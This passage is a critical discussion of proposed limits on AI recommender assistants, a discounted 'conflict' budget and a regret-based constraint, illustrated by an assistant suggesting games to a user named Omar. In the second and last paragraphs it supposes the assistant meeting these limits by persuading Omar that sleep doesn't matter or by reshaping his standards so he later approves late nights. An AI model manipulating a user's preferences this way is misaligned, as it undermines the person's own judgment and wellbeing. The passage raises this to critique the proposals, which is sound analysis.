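D is the amount of conflict at each moment, and γ, which is at most 1, can make later conflict count for less. Suppose an assistant recommends games to Omar, and each night he is torn between playing and sleeping, with a conflict of 1. If γ is 0.9, three such nights add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. If the permitted total is 2, the assistant has to behave differently.

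But it could reduce the conflict either by helping Omar to sleep or by persuading him that sleep doesn't matter. Huck Finn could likewise have ended his inner conflict by losing his sympathy for Jim. A limit on conflict doesn't determine which side should give way, and Kanwal and Tran don't say who would decide how much conflict to permit.

Another of their limits, based on regret, is that a system should avoid any course of events that the person would reject when looking back from its end. This assumes a different kind of self-knowledge than ordinary RLHF does. The person has to judge their own life well in hindsight, but doesn't need a settled preference at the start or to know what they will want later. The limit fits Taylor's view that people partly form their wants by coming to understand them, and it would make Omar's judgment after a year with the assistant the deciding one.

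By then the assistant may have changed the standards Omar judges by. If it had spent the year teaching him to enjoy late nights, he might look back and approve. Kanwal and Tran also want limits on manipulation, which might rule this out. But to apply any of these limits, the assistant would have to estimate his preferences from what he does and says, so it would still need to know when to believe him.
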